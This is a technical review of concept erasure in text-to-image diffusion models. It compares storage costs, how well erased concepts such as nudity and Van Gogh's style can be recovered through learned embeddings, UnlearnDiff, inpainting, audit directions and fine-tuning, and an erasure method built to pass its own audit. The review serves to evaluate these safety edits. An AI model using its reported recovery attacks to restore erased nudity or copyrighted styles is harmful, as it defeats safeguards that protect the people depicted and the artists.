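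The best evidence on subspaces is still that recovery dropped sharply when Nguyen and colleagues erased three embeddings instead of two. But the number of directions is only one influence on the result. The table compares variants of SuMa that erase Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and construct the target subspace in essentially the same way. Recovery is the success rate of the CCE attack.

| Variant | Recovery | FID on COCO |
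|---|---|---|
| Standard SuMa | 5% | 17.18 |
| Reference embeddings from training step 30 | 5% | 18.82 |
| Reference embeddings from training step 70 | 37% | 17.05 |
| No term to hold the reference subspace in place | 5% | 19.32 |
| Target pushed away instead of mapped | 3% | 20.27 |
| ESD in place of Concept Ablation | 7% | 20.16 |
| UCE in place of Concept Ablation | 52% | 17.54 |

Recovery ranges from 3% to 52% even though the edits target much the same subspace. The variants that leave Van Gogh easy to recover have low FIDs, and most that remove him thoroughly have higher ones. Standard SuMa largely avoids this trade-off for Van Gogh, but not for characters such as Grumpy Cat and R2D2. A test of rank or mask size therefore needs to hold the loss, reference and amount of training fixed, since changing any of these can matter as much as changing the sparsity.

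## How much storage does a sparse edit save?

Novello and Tonello report that the zeros in SPACE's edited matrices reduce the storage those matrices need by about 70%. That is compared with saving dense matrices in full, a reasonable baseline if the recipient gets the whole edited model. If the recipient already has the original model, a dense edit can take up far less space than SPACE's sparse matrices.

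### The measured files

Novello and Tonello measured the size of the weights that each method modified in SDXL. UCE, RECE and Concept Ablation each needed 630 MB, and SPEED needed 402 MB. SPACE needed 188 MB after erasing Van Gogh, 196 MB after erasing three artists and 208 MB after erasing nudity. On Juggernaut-XL, SPACE's files ranged from 149 MB at the weakest penalty to 71 MB at the strongest.

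These are file sizes, which don't translate directly into numbers of weights. For example, SPEED edits only the value matrices, which have the same shapes as the key matrices, so its file should be half the size of UCE's, or 315 MB, but it is listed as 402 MB.

A count of the weights makes SPEED's figure look stranger still. According to *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), SDXL has cross-attention only where the U-Net is two or four times its base width, which means 640 or 1,280 channels. Each text embedding has 2,048 numbers. There are 140 key and value matrices, 120 of them with 1,280 rows and 20 with 640:

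$$120\times1280\times2048+20\times640\times2048=340{,}787{,}200$$

This agrees with the 340 million that Novello and Tonello give. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the matrices take 682 MB, or 650 MB if a megabyte means $2^{20}$ bytes. UCE's 630 MB is less than either, so the files were probably compressed. SPEED's 402 MB is more than the 341 MB its value matrices would take uncompressed at 16 bits, so perhaps that file holds 32-bit numbers. The preprint doesn't explain the size, so the comparison between SPACE and SPEED is less reliable than the one between SPACE and UCE.

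Novello and Tonello plot the size of the matrices when saved with ZIP compression and in compressed sparse row (CSR) format, but they don't state which one their tables use. The 630 MB figure appears to be the ZIP size.

### What it costs to record where the zeros are

A sparse format leaves out the zeros but has to record where the other entries belong. CSR does this with three lists. Take the matrix

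$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0.3&0&0\\0.7&0&0&0.2\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first list holds the non-zero values (0.3, 0.7 and 0.2). The second holds their column numbers, counted from zero (1, 0 and 3). The third marks where each row begins and ends in the other two lists (0, 1, 3 and 3), so the first row has one entry, the second has two and the third has none.

The third list is negligible in a large matrix. A matrix with 1,280 rows and 2,048 columns needs 1,281 row markers, but at 85% sparsity it has 393,216 non-zero weights, each with its own column number. How much CSR saves therefore depends on the size of the column numbers. With 32-bit column numbers, each non-zero weight takes two bytes for its value and four for its position, so the average over all entries, including zeros, is $0.15\times(2+4)=0.9$ bytes.

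A bitmap, an alternative to CSR, uses one bit per entry to mark whether a value is present, then lists the nonzero values. With 15% of entries nonzero and 2 bytes per value, the average is $0.15\times2+0.125=0.425$ bytes per entry. The table applies the same calculation to all 340.8 million weights.

| Format, 16-bit weights | Bytes per entry at 85% zeros | Saved | All key and value matrices | Saves space only above |
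|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2 | None | 682 MB | Not applicable |
| CSR, 64-bit column numbers | 1.5 | 25% | 511 MB | 80% zeros |
| CSR, 32-bit column numbers | 0.9 | 55% | 307 MB | 67% zeros |
| CSR, 16-bit column numbers | 0.6 | 70% | 204 MB | 50% zeros |
| Bitmap | 0.425 | 79% | 145 MB | 6% zeros |

Sixteen bits are more than enough to store a column number when there are 2,048 columns. But PyTorch, the software library researchers usually use to run these models, offers only 64-bit column numbers, the default, or 32-bit ones, according to its documentation (PyTorch's *torch.sparse*, 2017). At 80% sparsity, the low end of SPACE's reported range, the 64-bit default would save no storage.

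A saving of 70% is therefore plausible, but it requires 85% zeros if the format uses 16-bit column numbers, or 90% if it uses 32-bit ones. The 71 MB file from Juggernaut-XL is so small that well over 90% of its weights must be zero in any of these formats. Novello and Tonello give SPACE's usual range as 80% to 90%.

### If the recipient has the original model

UCE's edit needs 630 MB only because Novello and Tonello save the edited matrices whole. Someone who already has SDXL needs only the change, which has a rank of at most one per erased embedding. For each matrix, it is enough to store a column as long as the matrix is tall and a row of 2,048 numbers:

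$$120\times(1280+2048)+20\times(640+2048)=453{,}120$$

At two bytes per value, these factors take 0.9 MB per erased embedding. UCE would have to erase more than 200 embeddings before they took as much space as SPACE's smallest SDXL file.

Even 0.9 MB is more than necessary, because the matrix $A$ by which UCE multiplies the key and value matrices is the same for all of them. For one erased embedding,

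$$A=I+(c^*-c)\,c^TM^{-1}$$

Two vectors of 2,048 numbers, $c^*-c$ and $c^TM^{-1}$, specify the edit to all 140 matrices and take 8 KB in total. $A$ has at most $2048^2$ entries, or 8.4 MB, however many concepts UCE erases. UCE is fast enough that the recipient could instead store only the list of concepts and recompute the edit.

SPACE could use a similar shortcut, although Novello and Tonello don't mention it. Someone with the original weights could rebuild the sparse matrices from SPACE's low-rank correction and the cut-off for its uniform shrinkage. For each target or preserved embedding, the correction needs the embedding itself and one column per matrix, or 168,448 numbers (0.34 MB). One target and two preserved artists, with one embedding each, would take about 1 MB instead of 188 MB, and the zeros contribute nothing to this saving. The reconstruction is exact only at the true minimum,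 and rounding could push a few weights across the cut-off.

One use Novello and Tonello propose for SPACE is a service that erases different concepts for each user by swapping in a lightweight set of matrices. For 100 users, SPACE's files would take about 19 GB and UCE's dense matrices 63 GB, while UCE's low-rank factors would take less than 0.1 GB at one embedding per user. Such a service would presumably keep the original model anyway, so the low-rank factors would suit its storage needs much better. SPACE may still be the better choice if UCE fails to remove the concept.

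### If the edited model is shipped alone

Novello and Tonello object that adapters and sparse autoencoders add to the total size and that users can detach them, which they can't do with SPACE. UCE's factors would be just as easy to detach if the developer shipped them separately.

But the developer can add the factors to the matrices before release, which gives an ordinary UCE edit. Mola and colleagues also note that their adapter takes no extra space once merged. They present being able to remove the adapter later as an advantage, since an operator can restore the concept when necessary. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether outsiders can access the model's files.

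SPACE makes the released model smaller than a merged dense edit would, by 442 MB for Van Gogh and 422 MB for nudity. The SDXL file on Stability AI's public download page, *stable-diffusion-xl-base-1.0*, is 6.94 GB, so the saving is about 6% of the whole model. It is nearly 9% of the U-Net alone, which Stability AI lists as a 5.14 GB file at 16-bit precision. Even if every key and value weight were zero, the model would shrink by less than 10%, because most of its weights are elsewhere.

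A sparse edit saves very little storage on Stable Diffusion 1.5, because all 19 million key and value weights take only 38 MB at 16 bits. The U-Net's 860 million weights take 1.7 GB.

The detachment argument also has limits for SDXL, because its original weights are public. A user who can replace parts of a model can download the original key and value matrices and put them back. Undoing a SPACE edit this way takes slightly more work than deleting an adapter, but the user can tell from the zeros which matrices to replace.

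### Memory while the model runs

A smaller file doesn't mean the model needs less memory. Novello and Tonello report that SDXL still uses about 9 GB of graphics memory to generate an image after a SPACE edit, the same as the original model and the UCE-edited one. They don't give a reason, but a program that unpacks the matrices into dense form has to store every zero again.

Keeping the matrices in CSR format with 32-bit column numbers would free 375 MB at 85% sparsity, about 4% of the total. It might also slow the model down, since sparse formats sometimes increase running time, according to PyTorch, which supports far fewer operations for them than for dense matrices. Any speedup would be small because keys and values depend on the prompt but not on the image, so a program can compute them once and reuse them at all 50 denoising steps.

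Some NVIDIA graphics processors can multiply faster when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. SPACE doesn't enforce this pattern, but if 85% of the weights were zero at random, only about 1.2% of the groups of four would break it. Setting a few more weights to zero could probably fix those groups. At 16 bits per weight, the format for this pattern takes 56% of the dense size, which is more than a bitmap or CSR with 32-bit column numbers would take. Novello and Tonello don't report trying this format.

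Making the edit on SDXL takes a peak of 8 GB of memory with either SPACE or UCE, compared with 14 GB for SPEED, 16 GB for RECE and 19 GB for Concept Ablation. UCE's edit isn't sparse, so sparsity can't be the reason for SPACE's low memory use.

### Adapters and masks

Other kinds of edit can also be small if the recipient has the original model. A pruning edit needs to store only the positions of the pruned weights, because their new values are all zero. P-ESD removed nudity by pruning roughly 10,000 weights, and a list of their positions would take about 40 KB at four bytes each.

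| Edit | Model | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE, edited matrices | SDXL | 188–208 MB | Measured file |
| Stability AI's example adapter, not for erasure | SDXL | 49.6 MB | Published file |
| UCE, factors for one embedding | SDXL | 0.9 MB | Calculated |
| SPARE, adapter for one concept | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3.1 MB | Reported |
| ConceptPrune, positions of zeros | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | About 4 MB | Calculated from 0.12% of the U-Net |
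| P-ESD, positions of zeros | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | About 40 KB | Calculated |

The ConceptPrune figure may be too low, because that share covers only one denoising step.

Published storage figures often measure different things. Mola and colleagues list UCE at 1.7 GB on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the size of the entire U-Net at 16 bits, although UCE changes only 38 MB of weights. They list SPM at 4.0 GB, although *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* describes its adapter as two vectors per layer, the same shape as a rank-one edit. Both figures evidently include a full copy of the model. They list SPARE at 0.03 GB, about ten times the 3.1 MB they report elsewhere in the paper.

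They also write that making SPARE's adapter sparse gives it a "significantly smaller parameter footprint". Sparsity reduces the number of model weights that change, but it doesn't make the adapter file smaller. The mask applies to the product $BA$, so the file still needs both thin matrices in full, and may need the mask too. For a key matrix with 1,280 rows and 768 columns, a rank-four adapter takes 16 KB at 16 bits, while a mask with one bit per entry takes 123 KB. Merging the adapter into the model avoids storing the adapter or mask separately, but the merged matrix is as large as the original.

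## What remains of the concept after the edit?

If an edited model draws an empty street when the prompt asks for a cat, the edit has broken the link between that prompt and pictures of cats, but it may have done nothing else. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that an unedited model also draws a coherent picture when the prompt is a random string of letters. A coherent image without a cat therefore doesn't show whether the model can still draw cats.

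### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways an edit could work. "Guidance-based avoidance" steers generation away from the concept but leaves the model able to draw it. "Destruction-based removal" makes images of the concept unlikely whatever the input. Setting $w_1$ to zero in the two-path circuit was avoidance, because the second path could still produce the picture.

To tell the two apart, they tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten objects and three artists' styles as targets. They used three main kinds of probe:

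- They searched for inputs that still produced the concept, using textual inversion to learn a new embedding and UnlearnDiff to find a prompt.
- They gave the edited model part of a picture to complete. This was either an image of the target with an area masked out or an unfinished image that the original model had begun.
- They added extra random noise after each denoising step, so that generation could leave its usual path. This probe supplies no new information about the concept.

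The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, averaged over the targets. The original model produced the unfinished images by running the first five of 50 steps. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Learned embedding | UnlearnDiff | Unfinished image | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
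| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

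The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model to generate the target more readily, then shifts the original weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent trains the model to make images of the target less likely.

All seven methods appear successful on ordinary prompts. With a learned embedding, however, the classifier recognised the target in 71.2% of UCE's images, close to the 78.0% for the unedited model. This is unsurprising because there is normally an embedding that exactly undoes UCE's edit. RECE's search for such embeddings helps considerably against UnlearnDiff but much less against textual inversion.

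The unfinished images show that the concept can also return with little guidance from the text. When the original model ran ten steps instead of five, recognition rose to 62.1% for UCE and from 3.2% to 21.2% for STEREO. An edit to the key and value matrices leaves the self-attention and convolutional layers unchanged, and those layers can evidently continue a picture that already contains the concept. SPACE also leaves them unchanged, so it may have the same weakness, but Lu and colleagues tested neither SPACE nor a pruning method.

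The noise results are harder to interpret because Lu and colleagues ran the probe several times and kept the image with the highest CLIP score for the target. They also report a recognition rate of about 17% for UCE with a standard sampler that adds some noise at each step. Most of the increase to 21.9% may therefore come from random sampling in general, which users can turn on through an ordinary setting.

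Classifier scores are of limited use in the inpainting test, where the model fills in the masked part of an image. The classifier detected the target in 62% to 69% of the completed images for every method, but its input included the unmasked part of the original image. CLIP scores computed inside the mask are more useful. They fell from 29.5 for the unedited model to 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO. A model edited with a task vector could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night*, although this kind of edit resists attacks that use learned embeddings well.

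STEREO and gradient ascent resisted most of the probes, but they also damaged unrelated concepts. Their accuracy on those concepts was only about 52%, compared with 75% for UCE. Some of their apparent destruction of the target concept may therefore be general damage to the model, which may also contribute to SPACE's low nudity rates.

Lu and colleagues also looked at what the models generated in place of the target as the edits grew stronger. Models edited with gradient ascent or task vectors tended to settle on one nearby alternative, while those edited with ESD produced more varied images. This fits Lu and colleagues' two categories, though they acknowledge the division isn't absolute.

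### Directions taken from the original model

Shi and colleagues used an audit called SAE-Audit to test for traces of the removed concept inside the edited network. It runs the original model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as "cat" and "dog", and uses sparse autoencoders to find features whose response to the target weakened after the edit. The audit combines about 30 of these features into a fixed direction and adds it to the edited model's activations during generation, without changing the prompt or the edited weights. As a control, it assigns the same values to randomly chosen features.

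The audit covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the share of test images in which a detector found the concept, with the result for random directions in brackets. It omits SDErasure, the sixth method.

| Concept | Original model | UCE | SPEED | MACE | ESD-x | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100% | 76% (0%) | 72% (3%) | 62% (0%) | 74% (0%) | 10% (0%) |
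| Nudity | 91% | 59% (5%) | 74% (0%) | 77% (0%) | 71% (6%) | 48% (0%) |
| Seurat | 84% | 78% (0%) | Not tested | 91% (0%) | 94% (0%) | 55% (0%) |
| Van Gogh | 68% | 15% (0%) | Not tested | Not tested | 12% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Monet | 47% | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

This is only indirect evidence about sparse edits, because none of the six methods is SPACE or a pruning method. UCE, which uses the same loss as SPACE, is the closest.

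The difference from random directions shows that disturbing the model isn't enough to bring a cat back. But the direction also supplies information about cats, and Shi and colleagues say that the edited model might be using an ability it retained or assembling the concept from what the direction provides. In one check, they added an earlier version of the cat direction to a model from which ESD-x had erased cats, then prompted it for dogs. A detector found cats in 29 of 40 images, compared with three for a random direction, so the direction can introduce a cat that the prompt doesn't mention. A model that had never learned to draw cats would be a better control than random features, but the audit doesn't include one.

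Shi and colleagues call the main results exploratory because each percentage comes from the better of two ways of choosing where to add the direction, and because they had seen some test results before they settled parts of the procedure. They therefore repeated the cat test after UCE on 48 new images, with every setting fixed beforehand. The detector found cats in seven images with the direction and in none with the random direction. Seven is a far lower rate than the original 76%, but the new prompts were harder, since the detector found cats in only 21 of the unedited model's images. When they selected features in a different way and tested the same 48 cases, the detector also found cats in 21 images.

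Human raters confirmed that some of the recovered cats were recognisable as cats and not just fur. In a separate sample of 20 images per condition, at least two of three raters recognised a cat in 12 images with the direction, two with the random direction and 18 from the original model. At least two raters judged that both the cat and the rest of the scene matched the prompt in ten images with the direction, one with the random direction and 16 from the original model.

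The detector's zeros for Monet don't prove that his style is gone, because it recognised his style in only 47% of the original model's images and so would have missed much of any recovery. A simpler direction, computed as the average difference in activations without using an autoencoder to select features, also brought back the brushwork of Monet and Van Gogh.

A test on FLUX.1-schnell, a newer diffusion transformer, gave a much weaker result. After an edit erased English springers, a classifier found the breed in 11 of 48 images with the direction, 8 with a random direction and 6 with neither. The three-image gap between the direction and a random one is too small to show much about how well the audit works on that architecture.

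This audit is useful for testing what the edit changed. An attacker would gain little from it, because building the direction requires the original model, which already draws the concept.

### The positions of pruned weights

Pruning can leave another kind of trace: the positions of the zeroed weights. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Roots Beneath the Cut* that these positions leak enough information to raise accuracy on erased classes from 8% to 54%.

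One proposed defence fills the zeros with random noise. If the noise is too weak, their positions remain visible, and if it is too strong, the erasure becomes less effective. Filling the zeros also eliminates the storage saving.

The finding may not extend to SPACE. Many of SPACE's zeros come from shrinkage that is the same for every concept, so their positions probably reveal less about the target, but this would need to be tested on SPACE. The leak would matter less with SDXL, since its original weights are public and anyone can restore them.

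### Can later training bring the concept back?

People often fine-tune public models on new images, and this can undo an edit by accident. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned it on images of other celebrities. In another test, they erased automobiles, ships and birds and fine-tuned the model on other objects. The table gives the share of images that showed an erased concept before and after fine-tuning.

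| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |

Scissorhands and SalUn are the closest of these methods to a sparse edit because they fine-tune only selected weights. With both methods, the erased celebrities returned almost completely after extra training, so choosing the weights carefully didn't make the erasure last. SalUn's result for objects is weaker evidence, because SalUn hadn't removed most of the objects before the extra training.

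UCE was much more stable, but this may partly reflect damage to the model. In the SPEED paper, erasing 100 celebrities with UCE also made most of the ones it was meant to preserve unrecognisable. Suriyakumar and colleagues say they focused on settings where the models remained useful, so damage probably isn't the whole explanation.

Another possible reason is that fine-tuning a key or value matrix changes it only along the embeddings in the new training prompts. If these overlap little with the erased embedding, the matrix's output for that embedding barely changes. Suriyakumar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a simplified linear model, in which some of the concept returns whenever the new training and the erasure share any directions.

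The two-weight example shows how overlap can undo an edit. Suppose someone fine-tunes the weights on images of the overlapping concept, $(1,1)$, until its output returns to 1.2. Gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount, because this embedding uses them equally:

| Edit | Weights after the edit | Weights after fine-tuning | Target's output, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
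| UCE | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.6 → 0.8 |
| SPACE, $\lambda=0.5$ | (0.475, 0) | (0.84, 0.36) | 0.475 → 0.84 |

Most of the target's original output of 1 has returned, although the training never involved the target. SPACE loses more of its erasure because it had damaged the overlapping concept more, which left more for the training to repair. The training also makes the zeroed weight nonzero, as it would in a real SPACE edit unless the person running the training held the zeros fixed. Real embeddings may overlap much less, so we can't use this example to predict how much of a concept would return in SDXL.

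Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that an erased object could appear when the prompt asked for something else. After fine-tuning, a prompt for an airplane sometimes produced an automobile, the erased object. This happened with ESD, UCE and MACE on at least one object task, but apparently not with SalUn or Scissorhands. A test that uses only prompts naming the erased concept would miss these cases.

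More recent results also depend on the method and concept. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) fine-tuned edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on images increasingly unlike the target. After an ESD-u edit, golf balls returned with fine-tuning on only 50 images, while Van Gogh's style took longer to return. His style didn't return after ESD-x or UCE. UCE had failed to erase golf balls even before fine-tuning, leaving them in 80% of images. Aladawi and colleagues suspect UCE's settings caused this failure, which seems plausible because UCE removed objects well in other tests.

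They also propose a six-minute hardening step that trains the edited model a little further while avoiding directions used by visually similar concepts. For ESD-u, this kept Van Gogh's style at 28.6%, just below their 30% threshold for revival. Golf balls still returned, later than without hardening for ESD-u and at the same point for ESD-x. They claim that later fine-tuning cannot undo the hardened erasure, but their golf ball results contradict this.

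Erasure may last better in newer architectures, but the evidence is thin. *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* reports that fine-tuning Flux models did not reliably bring back erased concepts. Its one numerical result, an erasure score of 0.194 compared with 0.20 without fine-tuning, comes from adding the erasure module to an already fine-tuned model. This shows that the module works on a fine-tuned model, but it does not test whether the erasure survives later fine-tuning.

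Stability under fine-tuning is also weak evidence about other kinds of residual trace. UCE was the most stable method in Suriyakumar and colleagues' tests but the easiest to bypass with a learned embedding in Lu and colleagues' tests. This may be because training on unrelated images does not involve searching for an input that would bring the concept back.

### Erasure designed to pass an audit

Deng and colleagues built their method, AVCE, around an audit that bypasses the prompt. The audit adds noise to an image of the target until it is 60% of the way back to the start of the denoising process, and the edited model then denoises it with an empty prompt. A classifier gives its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the result still shows the target. A lower score means the edited model reconstructed less of the concept.

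AVCE first searches for embeddings far from the target's name that produce the same content, and combines them into a new embedding to erase. It then edits the cross-attention matrices with a formula similar to UCE's, but also changes self-attention. From image features at the positions where the model draws the concept, it computes a matrix $\Sigma$ and replaces the self-attention key and value matrices $W$ with

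$$W(I+\kappa\Sigma)^{-1}$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength. If one concept has the visual direction $(1,0)$ and $\kappa=1$, this halves the layer's response along that direction and leaves $(0,1)$ unchanged. The rank of this change is at most the number of erased concepts. AVCE then fine-tunes both kinds of attention for 500 steps, which removes that limit, so the finished edit is neither sparse nor necessarily low-rank.

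The results on SDXL are strong. After Deng and colleagues erased a group of everyday objects, a classifier recognised them in 8% of images from ordinary prompts, down from 87%. The audit score was 0.18, compared with 0.62 to 0.85 for the other methods that had meaningful scores. General image quality fell somewhat, with FID on COCO captions rising from 11.92 to 14.87. UCE and RECE also removed the objects but ruined the model's other images.

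For nudity, AVCE reduced NudeNet's detections of breasts, genitals or buttocks across the I2P prompts from 266 to 29, while RECE left 78 and UCE left 126. The Ring-A-Bell attack succeeded 11.8% of the time against AVCE and 64.7% of the time against STEREO. The audit score was 0.21 for AVCE and at least 0.65 for every other method.

These scores are weaker evidence that the other methods hide concepts. In the object test, apart from AVCE, the methods that left the model usable still let it draw the targets in 64% to 78% of images from ordinary prompts. Those edits had plainly not worked on SDXL, so the audit unsurprisingly found the concepts too. A comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5 covers only one concept, golf balls, but it is more informative because some methods blocked hostile prompts there and still failed the audit.

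The edited model is also given a noisy picture of the target, so the audit's results can't fully separate what the model retained from what the picture supplied. A model trained without the concept would provide a baseline, but Deng and colleagues don't report one.

AVCE gets a low audit score partly because it trains the model to remove the kind of internal response that the audit measures. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one such audit, that another might find traces it missed, and that they didn't test attacks adapted to AVCE. They also didn't test whether fine-tuning brings the erased concepts back.
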